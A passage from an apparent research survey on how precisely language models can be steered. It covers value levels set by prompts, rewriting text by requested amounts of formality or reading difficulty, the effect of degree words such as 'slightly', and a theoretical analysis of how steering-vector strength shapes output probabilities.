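Some values barely moved in either direction when averaged over the ten models. Conformity (restraining actions that might upset others or break social norms) was the clearest case among Schwartz's values. Hedonism and most of the human rights rose reliably at positive levels but hardly fell at negative ones. Many other values moved in both directions.

Security scores mostly moved down, because the default answers already supported security strongly and left little room to rise. Small gains there are not evidence of a faulty dial, since a user who asks for strong support and gets a score of 8 has received it, even if the default was already 7.

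The limits of the scale are less likely to explain the Hedonism result. The default score would have to be near −10 to leave no room for a fall, and answers that ignore a value usually score near neutral. The models' training or the wording of the request is a more likely cause.

A separate test on questions from ValueNet gives average scores for four values.

| Value | Score when told to reject it | Score when told to value it | Difference |
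|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | −3.3 | 6.5 | 9.8 |
| Humility | 2.5 | 6.7 | 4.2 |
| Face (protecting one's public image) | 5.1 | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| Conformity | 4.7 | 7.1 | 2.4 |

The scores for the positive instruction are all similar, so nearly all the variation comes from the negative one. Prompts to reject Conformity still produced answers that clearly supported it.

Changing the instruction largely solved this problem. In Schwartz's theory, Conformity has two parts, following rules and avoiding upsetting other people. When the prompt rejected these parts rather than Conformity as a whole, the score fell from 4.7 to −1.7. The models could therefore write answers that oppose Conformity, but the original instruction had not elicited them. The same approach made little difference for Benevolence. Humility has no such parts, so Kim and colleagues used its neighbors, Conformity and Benevolence,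 instead. This lowered the score less than the direct instruction did.

The slides summarize the asymmetry as "Models steer up easily, down rarely". That is too sweeping, given the results for Security and the large falls in the four most steerable models. It also may not hold in other languages. In Arabic, Chinese and Korean, three models moved about equally in both directions on Benevolence, Power and Achievement.

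### Is "strongly" more than "slightly"?

For the prompts with user texts, Kim and colleagues define each level as a range of scores: −10 to −7 for −2, −7 to −3 for −1, 3 to 7 for +1, and 7 to 10 for +2. The midpoints are −8.5, −5, 5 and 8.5. Moving from +1 to +2 should add 3.5 points, while moving from −1 to +1 should add 10, or 5 per unit of the dial. A model that scored at every midpoint would therefore be monotone but not quite proportionate.

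If the same ranges apply to the worded levels, every negative instruction should produce a score of −3 or lower. Of the four values in the ValueNet test, only Benevolence scored that low. All four positive scores fell within the requested range of 3 to 10, but a model with a default score of 7 could do the same even if the instruction had no effect.

The evidence that +2 has a stronger effect than +1 is mostly indirect. When a prompt set one value to +2 and a similar value to +1, the balance shifted toward the value set higher, and swapping the levels shifted it back. "Strongly" and "slightly" therefore have different effects, in the right order, at least for similar values. Charts in the appendix plot all four levels for every value, but the written analysis groups values by the direction in which they move and does not test whether the steps are equal. Kim and colleagues call the response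 "graded" but acknowledge that exact control "is not always realized", especially for negative levels and combinations of values.

Results were less encouraging when Chen and Shen (2026), in *Value Alignment Tax*, put two, four or eight examples in the prompt to shift four models' judgments on four Schwartz values. In 13 of the 16 combinations of model and value, the gain on the target value fell at least once as the number of examples rose. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Hedonism, the gains were 0.76, 0.65 and 0.83 with two, four and eight examples. For GPT-4o mini and Stimulation, the value of novelty and excitement, they were −0.11, −0.18 and −0.14, so the examples shifted the model's judgments in the wrong direction at every setting.

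Many of these differences are small enough to be noise. Changing the number of examples is also a weak way to vary intensity, since using eight examples instead of two does not increase how much of a value is requested. The extra examples may only make the same request clearer.

### Activations and long conversations

Kim and colleagues also tried to control values without a prompt, using Qwen3 32B. They adapted persona vectors, a published method for making steering vectors from a description of a trait, using Schwartz's values as the traits. They varied the steering strength from −10 to 10 and recorded the largest effect in each direction. Steering shifted some values but gave limited control. In a second method, they trained a small network to convert a numerical representation of a value into an input for the model, and its effects were also weak.

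This comparison is narrow because Qwen3 was one of the less steerable models even with prompts, and because the largest effect shows how far a dial can move behavior but not how behavior changes at the settings in between. Still, the result agrees with the benchmark by Zhou and colleagues, in which prompting usually beat steering for writing styles.

The effect of a prompt fades over a conversation, which a permanent push on the activations might avoid. In another experiment, Kim and colleagues instructed Gemma 3 and Qwen3 to strongly value or strongly reject Benevolence, then asked them 100 questions in a single conversation. They repeated this 50 times for each level, with the questions in a different order. The scores drifted toward neutral after both instructions, slightly faster after the negative one. The same dial setting can therefore produce different behavior at the start and end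 of a conversation.

### Setting several values at once

People hold many values, so a useful system would need several dials that work together. *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* found that control dropped when prompts combined two style concepts, which suggests that making dials work together is difficult.

The effects of two similar values roughly added up. Kim and colleagues plotted the change in each answer as an arrow, with one value on each axis, and the arrow's slope followed the requested ratio.

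Opposed values interfered with each other. When a prompt told models to strongly reject both Conformity and Hedonism, both scores should have fallen by similar amounts. Often only one dropped sharply, while the other fell slightly or even rose. This makes some sense, since someone who rejects pleasure may sound dutiful and someone who rejects social rules may sound self-indulgent.

Prompts with five values always had one value at +2, two at +1, one at −1 and one at −2, and the experimenters varied which value had which level. The value at +2 largely determined the answer. Negative settings mostly weakened a value without reversing it. For example, when Universalism was at +2 and Benevolence at −2, Benevolence usually ended up near neutral. The −2 instruction also contains the word "strongly", so that word alone can't explain why the +2 value dominates.

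When a prompt combined a slight increase in Conformity with strong Universalism, Conformity sometimes fell below its default. The Universalism setting outweighed the Conformity setting, so the drop doesn't mean that the Conformity dial itself failed.

### Which side effects should count?

Schwartz's theory predicts that values move together, which makes it harder to say what counts as a side effect. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Value Alignment of Large Language Models* (Guo, Yao and colleagues, 2025) criticizes existing methods for often treating values as independent.

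Han and colleagues measured these connections in GPT-4o. Their benchmark asks realistic questions with several possible answers, and the model rates on a six-point scale how similar each answer is to its own thoughts. An answer counts toward a value only if how strongly people identified with the answer correlated at least 0.3 with how much they care about the value. The prompt told GPT-4o that it held a value and defined that value, so this dial has only two settings, on and off. The table shows six of the ten values they tested.

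| Steered toward | Change in that value | Largest rise elsewhere | Largest fall elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | +0.55 | Achievement, +0.49 | Universalism, −1.10 |
| Universalism | +0.66 | Security, +0.59 | Power, −0.41 |
| Hedonism | +0.77 | Stimulation, +0.24 | Benevolence, −0.89 |
| Tradition | +0.70 | Conformity, +0.75 | Benevolence, −0.75 |
| Security | +0.56 | Self-Direction, +0.84 | Stimulation, −0.67 |
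| Benevolence | +0.11 | Security, +1.08 | Stimulation, −0.36 |

All ten target values rose, but the target rose more than any other value in only four cases. Steering toward Power lowered Universalism twice as much as it raised Power.

Two features of the scoring may exaggerate these connections. One answer can count toward several values, so agreeing with it may raise Power and Achievement together. Han and colleagues also subtract the model's average rating from every score. This removes a general tendency to agree, but a value's score can then fall even when the model's ratings for that value stay the same, because its ratings for other values rose.

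Chen and Shen would count all of these changes as a loss of precision, whether or not they are welcome. They calculate each side effect by dividing the change in the other value by the gain in the target. By this measure, the Power prompt has a side effect of −1.10/0.55 = −2.0 on Universalism and 0.49/0.55 = 0.9 on Achievement. The Benevolence prompt has a side effect of 9.8 on Security, mainly because its gain on Benevolence was so small.

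The alternative is to compare the changes with human values and count only the unexpected ones. Han and colleagues checked 11 pairs of values, including Power and Universalism, that should rise together or move in opposite directions under Schwartz's theory. GPT-4o matched the prediction for all 11. Yehudai and colleagues found a similar pattern in seven models. They prompted each model with one dominant value at a time, gave it a standard values questionnaire, and mapped how the ten values correlated. The maps had a similarity of about 0.8 to those of human respondents, where 1 is a perfect match.

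But these human correlations describe differences between people. People who care more about power tend to care less about universalism, but this does not prove that making one person more ambitious would make them care less about others. The prompts in these experiments blur the distinction because they have the model imagine a person who values power. Lower Universalism is realistic for such a person, but it is harder to justify in an assistant whose developer only wants it to give more weight to status in career advice.

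Some of GPT-4o's changes fail even the more lenient standard. When the prompt asked for Security, Self-Direction (independent thought and action) rose more than Security did, even though it is on the other side of Schwartz's circle. The Tradition prompt lowered Benevolence (concern for family and friends) by 0.75, although the two values are close on the circle. A developer who wanted a more traditional assistant might accept the extra Conformity as part of the request, but would have no reason to expect less Benevolence.

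## Rewriting text by a requested amount

It is hard to say how much less Universalism a model should show when a prompt asks for more Power. Changes in reading level and word count are easier to evaluate because a short program can measure both before and after a rewrite. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) used attributes like these to separate two faults that most scores combine: changing the requested attribute by the wrong amount, and changing something else as well. AAAI published the paper in its AI alignment track in March 2026.

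The model receives a text and a request, such as to make it slightly longer and much more formal, and returns a rewritten version. The dials here are therefore text attributes rather than values.

### Four attributes that rules can measure

Chang and colleagues chose reading difficulty, formality, length and lexical diversity (how varied the vocabulary is). They put each on a scale from 0 to 1 that covers the middle 95 percent of values in 8,303 texts from news sites, Reddit, novels and television recaps.

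| Attribute | Measure | Value at 0 | Value at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading difficulty | Flesch–Kincaid score, in US school grades | 2.8 | 12.9 |
| Formality | Heylighen–Dewaele score | 40.4 | 69.1 |
| Lexical diversity | Average length of a passage before its words repeat too much | 44.8 | 128.5 |
| Length | Number of words | 78 | 1,509 |

The Flesch–Kincaid score is 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59. The formality score rises with the share of nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles, and falls with the share of pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections. These formulas are repeatable but crude, so Chang and colleagues checked them by having Llama 3.1 8B judge whether each original or its rewrite ranked higher on each attribute. Its judgments matched the formulas 84 percent of the time for length, 73 percent for reading difficulty and for formality,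 and 67 percent for diversity. Some of the disagreement may come from errors by the judge, which is a small model.

The main test used 64 texts with 32 requests each. Each request changed three attributes by 0.1 to 0.7 and left the fourth alone. The prompt expressed these amounts in words, using "slightly" for changes below 0.2, "much" for changes above 0.5, and no modifier in between. "Slightly harder to read" means up to two school grades, "harder to read" means two to five, and "much harder to read" means more than five. The prompt doesn't include the numbers, so the scoring treats all changes within one range as equal.

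This convention works badly for length because a step of 0.2 is 286 words, however long the original is. A request to make a 100-word text "longer" therefore calls for 286 to 716 extra words. Most people would be happy with far fewer, so some of the measured error must come from this choice of scale.

### Error along the request and across it

With four attributes, every text is a point in a four-dimensional space. Call the source z₀, the target z\* and the model's output ẑ. The requested change is r = z\* − z₀, and the error is e = z\* − ẑ. The total error is the length of e, the straight-line distance from output to target. Chang and colleagues split it into a part along the request and a part at right angles to it:

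e∥ = |e · r| / ‖r‖

e⊥ = √(‖e‖² − e∥²)

They then divide the two parts by different lengths:

miscalibration = e∥ / ‖z\* − z₀‖

orthogonality = e⊥ / ‖ẑ − z₀‖

Miscalibration is the size of the error divided by the size of the requested change. It is 0 if the model moved the text by the requested amount and 1 if the model did nothing. It has no sign, so 0.5 can mean half the requested change or one and a half times as much. Orthogonality is the sideways error divided by the distance the text actually moved, which equals the sine of the angle between the requested change and the actual one. It is 0 when the text moves along the line of the request and 1 when it moves at a right angle to it.

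In one published example, a version of Llama 3.1 8B with extra training was prompted to make a news article about a television talent show much more informal and to change nothing else. The article scored 0.703 for reading difficulty and 0.568 for formality. The target kept reading difficulty at 0.703 and lowered formality to 0.004. The model's slangy rewrite scored 0.970 for reading difficulty and 0.000 for formality.

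The requested change is (0, −0.564), with a length of 0.564. The actual change is (0.267, −0.568), with a length of 0.628. The error is (−0.267, 0.004), which is 0.004 along the requested direction and 0.267 perpendicular to it. Miscalibration is 0.004/0.564 = 0.007, so calibration is nearly perfect. Orthogonality is 0.267/0.628 = 0.43.

Formality fell by almost exactly the right amount, but the reading level rose from grade 9.9 to grade 12.6. The model added filler words that lengthened the average sentence from 23 words to 33, and longer sentences raise the Flesch–Kincaid grade even when they are chatty. A human reader might not find the new version any harder, in which case the side effect is an artifact of the formula.

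When a request covers several attributes, orthogonality also counts changes made in the wrong proportions. Suppose a user asks for increases of 0.3 in both difficulty and formality, and the model raises difficulty by 0.6 and leaves formality unchanged. Miscalibration is 0 because the text moved the full requested distance in the requested direction, but orthogonality is 0.71 even though the model changed only an attribute the user had mentioned. The main test always requested changes to three attributes at once, so its orthogonality scores combine these errors with unrequested changes to other attributes.

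### Larger models change the right amount but still drift

Llama 3.3 70B had a median total error of 0.452, and GPT-4.1 did slightly better, at 0.429. Choosing a random level for every attribute would give 0.770. If the whole error fell on reading difficulty, 0.452 would be about four and a half school grades.

Larger models came closer to the requested amount. Median miscalibration was 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B and below 0.5 for Llama 3.3 70B. Chang and colleagues say such values may be acceptable, since a model cannot determine exactly how large a change "slightly" or "much" calls for.

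Orthogonality fell only from 0.816 in Llama 3 8B to 0.718 in Llama 3.3 70B. A sine of 0.718 corresponds to an angle of 46 degrees, so the typical rewrite moved slightly further perpendicular to the requested change than along it. This is still better than a step in a random direction in four dimensions, which has a median orthogonality of about 0.91, ignoring the edges of the scale and the grouping into ranges. Among the GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models too, larger and newer models were less miscalibrated, but many orthogonality scores were near 1.

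Both ratios can improve while the total error hardly changes, because their denominators differ. A model that makes larger edits at the same angle comes closer to the requested amount, but it also makes larger changes that weren't requested.

These averages show that the dial is far from proportionate. Because they combine all the step sizes, they don't show whether it is monotonic, which would require "much more formal" to reliably produce a more formal text than "slightly more formal".

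### Harder to read also means more formal

To study changes that a request didn't ask for, Chang and colleagues looked at requests that mentioned reading difficulty but not formality. When Llama 3.3 70B made a simple, informal text harder to read, it usually made it more formal too. The effect was weaker for texts that were already difficult.

Formality and reading difficulty often go together in ordinary writing, but a writer can change one without the other. Replacing short words with longer synonyms raises the Flesch–Kincaid score but leaves the formality score unchanged, because the parts of speech stay the same. A writer can also use shorter sentences to offset the effect of a formal style's longer words on the Flesch–Kincaid score.

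This entanglement can make a model look better than it is, because a model that always raises both attributes together will do well whenever a user wants both raised. Chang and colleagues therefore separated requests to move difficulty and formality in the same direction from requests to move them in opposite directions, such as harder to read but less formal. Llama 3.3 70B had a total error of 0.404 on the first kind and 0.535 on the second. The largest GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models in the test also did worse when the directions differed.

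A small follow-up suggests that the models introduce some correlations between attributes themselves, rather than only carrying them over from the source texts. Several attributes were positively correlated in the source texts, but after accounting for the source and the request, many of those correlations became negative in Llama 3.1 8B's rewrites.

### Better prompts and repeated attempts

Changing the prompt made the amount of change more accurate but didn't stop the drift. The standard prompt warned the model not to change anything else, even if the result sounded awkward. Removing this warning and adding specific advice, such as using fewer contractions, lowered Llama 3.1 8B's median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444. Perhaps the warning had made the model too cautious. Asking it to plan its edits first also helped a little. Drift, measured by orthogonality, remained high with every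 prompt.

Best-of-N sampling generates N rewrites and keeps the one closest to the target. With four attempts, Llama 3.1 8B's median error fell to 0.404, lower than GPT-4.1's with one attempt, and its orthogonality fell to 0.673. The small model can therefore produce good rewrites, but it rarely does so on the first try. Each further doubling of N lowered the median error by at most 0.031, so 128 attempts could not bring it below about 0.25. The method also requires a numerical target, which few users have.

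### Training the model to hit the target

Chang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, which changes a model's weights so that highly rewarded outputs become more likely. Llama 3.1 8B wrote 64 versions of each text, and versions closer to the target earned a higher reward. To keep the problem manageable, they used only reading difficulty and formality, and each training request changed just one of them. The table gives average results for 1,024 requests on texts the model had not seen in training.

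| Llama 3.1 8B | Total error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.210 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 attempts | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained to reduce total error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Trained to reduce miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained to reduce orthogonality only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

Chang and colleagues give the same total error, 0.210, for the untrained model's single attempts and for the best of its 128 attempts. The single-attempt figure is probably a misprint, because picking the closest of 128 rewrites should lower the error.

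Training on the total error made the dial much better calibrated. One attempt from the trained model beat the best of 128 from the original model. But side effects, measured by the orthogonality score, rose slightly, from 0.147 to 0.160. Both scores are much lower than those in the main test, partly because this test has only one other attribute to disturb, so they do not mean that this small model had fewer side effects than Llama 3.3 70B.

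The last two rows show why a dial needs to be checked for both miscalibration and unrequested changes. Rewarding a model only for changing formality by the right amount doesn't discourage it from changing reading difficulty too. If a model is rewarded only for avoiding unrequested changes, it can ignore the size of the request, and its miscalibration of 1.463 is worse than the score for doing nothing.

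The small rise in orthogonality is misleading because the original model often avoided side effects by returning the source text word for word, which it did in 135 of the 1,024 cases (13.2 percent). A copy has a miscalibration of 1 but no sideways movement. If each copy's orthogonality counts as 0, the other 889 rewrites averaged 0.147 × 1,024/889 = 0.169, slightly worse than the trained model's 0.160. The trained model never copied, and its rewrites generally shared much less wording with the sources, so it made larger edits with about the same angle of drift.

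Training also helped with requests to move the two attributes in opposite directions, although it included only single changes. Before training, orthogonality was 0.114 higher on average for these requests than for requests to move both attributes the same way. Afterward, the gap was 0.005. In one example, the prompt asked for a more formal but easier version of a Reddit post written at a grade 6 level. The original model used long words such as "aforementioned" and raised the level to grade 13.2. The trained model also used longer words, but it cut the average sentence from 22.5 words to 12.5, and the level fell to 5.8.

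A later experiment on Russian texts also achieved better control, but with a large change in length. *CEFR-oriented Russian Text Simplification Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a model to rewrite texts for learners at a requested level of the CEFR, the European scale of language ability. Human evaluators placed 45 of 60 rewrites at the right level. As the level fell, the texts became much shorter, and their meaning moved further from the original, especially in scientific texts. Some shortening may be unavoidable for beginners.

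### Reading levels in newer models

The models that Chang and colleagues tested, such as GPT-4.1, o3-mini and Qwen3, date from 2025 or earlier. *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* (Zhou, Siddeeq et al., 2026) tested gpt-5-mini, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash on a related task. The models had to write passages from scratch at one of five reading levels, and a program estimated each passage's school grade by averaging four readability formulas. Only 21 to 32 percent of the passages fell within the intended range of grades.

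The average errors at each level give an approximate response curve. The last column covers all three models.

| Requested level | Middle of the target range (grade) | Average grade of the passages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 3.8 to 5.3 |
| 2 | 9 | 5.8 to 7.3 |
| 3 | 11 | 16.5 to 17.7 |
| 4 | 13 | 21.6 to 24.6 |
| 5 | 17 | 25.6 to 28.6 |

The averages rise at every step, so this dial is monotone but far from proportionate. Moving from level 2 to level 3 should have added two grades but added at least nine. The exact values are uncertain because there were only 38 passages per model, but all three models had a threshold in the same place.

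Reading level also affected length. In pilot runs the passages were too short, especially at easier levels, so at level 1 the experimenters had to request 40 percent more words than they wanted.

Their remedy was an editing loop. A program calculates the text's reading level, and if it misses the target range, the model replaces words, restructures sentences or does both. The program accepts an edit only if it moves the text closer to the target and keeps enough of the names, numbers and keywords. The loop raised gpt-5-mini's success rate from 31.6 percent with a single prompt to 92.5 percent, and Grok 4.1 Fast's from 21.1 percent to 98.8 percent. It needed fewer than two rounds of editing on average.

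The comparison is not exact, because the loop edited existing passages while the single prompts generated new text. The loop also keeps editing until it satisfies the same formula that later scores it, so its high success rate is little evidence that people find the text easier to read. Best-of-N sampling has the same weakness. The content check is also loose enough to pass a rewrite that turns a 20 percent increase into a 20 percent decrease.

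Still, the loop resembles how people use chatbots. Chang and colleagues allowed only one request per text, but a real user can reply that the new version is too formal. Because users can see the result and adjust it, a poorly calibrated dial matters less to them.

### "Slightly" as a number

A model can miss a target because it misjudges how much the user wants or because it cannot write a text with exactly that much of the attribute. Tabach (2026), in *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, removed the second problem by having Claude Haiku 4.5 choose a number instead of writing a text. The prompt said that architects should spend, for example, "slightly" or "dramatically" more time on innovation, and the model chose what share of their time should go to it.

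Ten degree words produced only five different median answers. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all gave 50 percent. "Moderately" gave 45 percent, less than "slightly", and the two strongest words gave 70 percent. So a model can fail to distinguish between degree words even before it has to write anything.

When the prompt included the current share, that share affected the answer more than the choice of word did. When the current share was 10 percent or less, the answers closely followed Tabach's ranking of the words. When it was 75 percent, all ten words raised it to 80 percent. When it was 89 percent, "slightly" still produced a small increase, but "considerably", "substantially" and "significantly" produced no change. In those cases the model usually wrote that the shares of the different tasks had to add up to 100 percent.

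Tabach tested one model and did not ask people the same questions. Many people might also treat "slightly" and "mildly" as synonyms, in which case the dial has fewer distinct settings than words.

### Style changes that nobody requested

Newer models still change style without being asked. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had gpt-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Claude Haiku model revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars. Even when told to make only minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31 to 56 percent and increased adjectives by 40 to 87 percent. Both changes raise the formality score that Chang and colleagues used. When the students revised their own essays, the share of each part of speech typically changed by less than 5 percent. The models' prompts also included an expert's feedback on each essay, so some of the changes may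 have been responses to it.

Asking a chatbot for one style can weaken another quality of its replies. In *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prompted GPT-5-mini, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3 8B for one of 12 styles, and a judge model compared each reply with one written without a style request. The judge rated replies to the "concise" prompt as more expert than the neutral ones in only 25.6 percent of comparisons, where 50 percent would mean no effect. These results are based on the judge's ratings, not word counts, and the judge may simply rate longer answers as more expert.

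Cho and colleagues tried to solve this by asking for both qualities, and tested five pairs of styles. With Llama 3, asking for a concise and expert reply restored the expertise but removed the conciseness. The reply was more concise than the neutral one in 48 percent of comparisons, down from 81 percent when the prompt asked only for conciseness. A prompt that asked only for expertise gave almost identical results on both qualities, so adding "concise" to it had almost no effect. Asking for efficiency also had less effect when the prompt asked for helpfulness too. In the other three pairs, the second request strengthened the effect of the first. For example, Qwen3's replies were more polite than neutral ones in 70 percent of comparisons when the prompt asked for politeness, and in 98 percent when it asked for politeness and efficiency.

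## What theory predicts when a steering vector is scaled up

A steering vector is easier to analyze than a degree word such as "slightly" because its dial is a number that multiplies a fixed push on the activations. No formula connects a degree word to a model's output, so experimenters have to test its effect. In an ICML 2026 paper, Taimeskhanov and colleagues solved a simplified language model exactly to predict the response curve, then compared the predictions with eleven real models. In the simplified model, each increase in the multiplier makes the target concept more likely, but equal increases have unequal effects, and most of the individual words that express the concept eventually become less likely.

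### A language model simple enough to solve

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It converts the text so far, called the context, into activations, then converts the activations into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

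The simplified model keeps only the end of this process and leaves out the earlier layers. Each context has its own list of numbers, h, which training can set freely, and the token scores are a linear function of that list, Wh.

The training data is just as simple, with every token belonging to exactly one concept and all the tokens in a context belonging to the same concept. For example, the tokens could be nine letters, where the three concepts are lowercase, uppercase and Greek, with three letters each. A token has one fixed probability after any context of its own concept and a lower fixed probability after any other context, so "c" is more likely after "aab" than after "ABB". The theory also assumes perfect training, so the model's probabilities exactly match the frequencies in the data.

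The steering vector v is, as usual, the difference between the mean h of contexts from the target concept and the mean h of an equal number of comparison contexts.

### Steering multiplies every probability

Because the scores are linear in h, adding αv to h changes each token's score by α times a fixed amount. That amount is the token's average score after the target contexts minus its average score after the comparison contexts. In a perfectly trained model, a token's score is the logarithm of its probability, plus a constant that is the same for every token and cancels in the softmax. Steering therefore adds αM(z) to the score of token z, where

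M(z) = (average of log p(z) after target contexts) − (average of log p(z) after comparison contexts)

Taimeskhanov and colleagues call M(z) the token's log-odds. It is positive for tokens that are typical of the target concept. Since the softmax raises e to the power of the score, adding αM(z) to the score multiplies the probability by exp(αM(z)), before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1:

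p_α(z) = p(z) exp(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′) exp(αM(z′))

The derivative of this expression shows which tokens gain:

dp_α(z)/dα = p_α(z) × (M(z) − average M)

The average weights each token's M by the token's current probability. A token gains probability only while its M is above this average. Steering keeps moving probability toward tokens with a higher M, which raises the average, so a token's M can start above the average and end up below it.

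Suppose the context is "Today I feel", the dial controls joy, and the only possible next words are "fine" (M = 0), "happy" (M = 1) and "ecstatic" (M = 2).

| Strength α | "fine" | "happy" | "ecstatic" | Average M | "happy" or "ecstatic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.59 | 1.42 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.84 | 1.81 | 0.97 |

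The probability of "happy" peaks at 0.27 when α is about 1.39, where the average M reaches 1. Beyond that point, "happy" loses probability to "ecstatic" faster than it gains probability from "fine". An experimenter who counted only "happy" would report a reversal, even though the combined probability of the two joyful words rises steadily.

### Words peak while the concept keeps rising

The first theorem generalizes this example. Each token's probability peaks at exactly one strength, except that it always rises for the tokens with the highest M and always falls for those with the lowest M. Tokens outside the target concept peak at lower strengths than tokens inside it. Where each token peaks also depends on the context, so the best strength for one prompt may be too high or too low for another.

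The second theorem is about the total probability of the target concept, F. Its rate of change is

dF/dα = F(1 − F) × (average M inside the concept − average M outside it)

The factor F(1 − F) is small when F is near 0 or 1 and largest when F is 0.5. The curve therefore tends to rise slowly at first, steepen in the middle and flatten at the end, in an S shape. In the example, the joyful words gain 29, 33 and then 14 percentage points.

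The theorem expresses this curve as a hyperbolic tangent, a standard S-shaped function, of another function of α. Any smooth rising curve between 0 and 1 can be written this way, so the limits on the slope are more informative than the form itself. The difference between the two averages is always positive, so the target concept never becomes less likely as α increases. This difference also cannot exceed the gap between the highest and lowest M in the vocabulary, so F can rise by at most a quarter of that gap per unit of strength, which in this model allows a steep threshold but rules out a true jump.

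Bigelow and colleagues started from Bayes' rule instead and reached a similar curve. They treat steering as a change in the probability the model assigns to a persona before it reads the prompt, and examples in the prompt as evidence for or against that persona. The two effects add in log-odds. A persona that starts at log-odds of −4 and gains 1 per unit of strength needs strength 4 to reach 50 percent probability, but only strength 1 if examples in the prompt have already added 3. The same small increase in strength could therefore do almost nothing in one conversation and change behavior sharply in another.

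On Llama 3.1 8B, this theory's predictions for strengths left out of the fitting correlated with the measured probabilities at 0.98 on average. When "yes" and "no" are the only possible answers, the difference in M is constant, so the simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues also predicts log-odds that rise linearly. The theories differ when there are more tokens. In the joy example, the log-odds of a joyful word rise in growing steps of 1.36, 1.60 and 1.80, because "ecstatic" gradually replaces "happy" and raises the average M among joyful words.

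### Small pushes cost little

The third theorem concerns general performance, measured by cross-entropy. This is the average of −log p for the token that actually comes next in ordinary text, so lower is better. For small strengths, steering increases it by approximately

½ × (variance of M) × α²

with the variance averaged over contexts. There is no term proportional to α because perfect training has already brought the cross-entropy to its minimum, where the curve is flat.

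In the joy example, the variance of M is 0.2875, so the formula gives an increase of 0.144α². The exact increase is 0.0015 at strength 0.1 and 0.0062 at strength 0.2, so doubling the strength roughly quadruples the increase. At strength 0.1, the probability of a joyful word has already risen from 0.200 to 0.221, which favors gentle steering. The formula is far less accurate at strength 2, where it gives 0.58 and the exact increase is 1.03.

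Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering necessarily harms overall performance. It does by their measure, but so would almost any change to a perfectly trained model. The measure also covers only text that resembles the training data. A vector that makes a model refuse dangerous requests might raise cross-entropy on web pages and still do what the developer wants.

### Very large strengths erase the prompt

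Unlike the simplified model, real models normalize the activations, rescaling them to a standard length, before computing the token scores. Just before this step, the activations are h + αv + R(α), where R(α) is what later layers add in response to the steering vector. Each layer also normalizes its own input, so R(α) stays within fixed limits while αv keeps growing. At very large strengths, the normalized activations therefore point almost entirely in the direction of v.

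Suppose v = (2, 0) and two prompts have activations of (0, 5) and (3, −4). If we ignore R(α), add v at strength 1 and rescale to a length of 1, the activations become (0.37, 0.93) and (0.78, −0.62). At strength 100 they become (1.00, 0.02) and (1.00, −0.02), which are almost identical, so the model predicts nearly the same next token whatever the user asked. Cross-entropy also levels off, whereas it keeps growing in the simplified model.

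This result weakens the guarantee that the target concept never becomes less likely. In a real model, the output at large strengths depends on which tokens the direction of v favors, and the proof doesn't require those tokens to belong to the target concept. The response curve could therefore level off well below 100 percent, or fall before leveling off.

### Tests on eleven models

The real models ranged from a one-layer GPT with 9 million parameters to Qwen3 8B. The others were two smaller versions of Qwen3, three sizes of GPT-2, two sizes of Gemma 3, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. Nine of the 12 concepts were traits or moods: apathetic, depression, evil, humorous, impolite, joy, lying, optimistic and sycophancy. The other three were the topics math, coding and medical. Some of these traits involve values, but none directly tests a value such as equality.

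Taimeskhanov and colleagues made each vector using 500 texts that showed the concept, which Gemma 3 12B wrote. In the main tests, the model being steered wrote 500 comparison texts from an empty prompt. The researchers then added the vector at one layer, at every position in the prompt.

As the theory predicts, most of the eight tokens that were most likely at strength 200 rose in probability, peaked and then fell as strength increased, while a few kept rising. These tokens were usually related to the concept, such as "happiness" and "laughter" for joy, or "terror" and "murderous" for evil. For lying, they included "absurd", "thieves" and "truth". The same pattern appeared with vectors built from only 10 texts of each kind.

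The theory describes the shape of the curves at intermediate layers, but it doesn't correctly identify which tokens will dominate there. When the experimenters steered the final layer, the tokens that came to dominate were the ones with extreme values of M, but at intermediate layers they generally were not.

For whole concepts, Gemma 3 12B judged whether each of the 384 answers per strength expressed the concept. Most of the curves were S-shaped, though the appendix describes the prediction more cautiously as "more often true than false". Joy gave cleaner curves than lying, Llama 2 was less consistent than other models, and steering an early layer gave erratic results. In some cases, the concept became less common over a range of strengths because the most likely next token was a hyphen or a period and the answers degenerated. The second theorem rules out such reversals for the simplified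 model.

The curve for evil in Gemma 3 1B rose early, dipped and then rose again. Taimeskhanov and colleagues traced the early rise to words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge had counted as evil. When they gave the judge examples of near misses, most of the early rise disappeared. The explanation is convincing, but they changed the judge's instructions after seeing a curve that didn't fit, and they show the revised curves only for evil and joy.

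Under the original instructions, a single word linked to a concept was enough for a text to count as expressing it, so a meaningless string of happy words would count as joy. The curves therefore show how often a concept's vocabulary appears, not whether the model gives a sensible answer in a joyful tone. Later trait experiments found that the curve can instead be an inverted U when judges rate how well an answer expresses a trait.

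A lenient judge can also make a dial seem to saturate early. Suppose the judge counts an answer as joyful if it contains at least one joyful word, and each token has a 1 percent chance of being such a word, independently of the others. A 100-token answer then has a 63 percent chance of counting as joyful. At 5 percent per token, the chance is 99 percent. Beyond that point the judged curve is almost flat, although the density of joyful words could still increase twentyfold.

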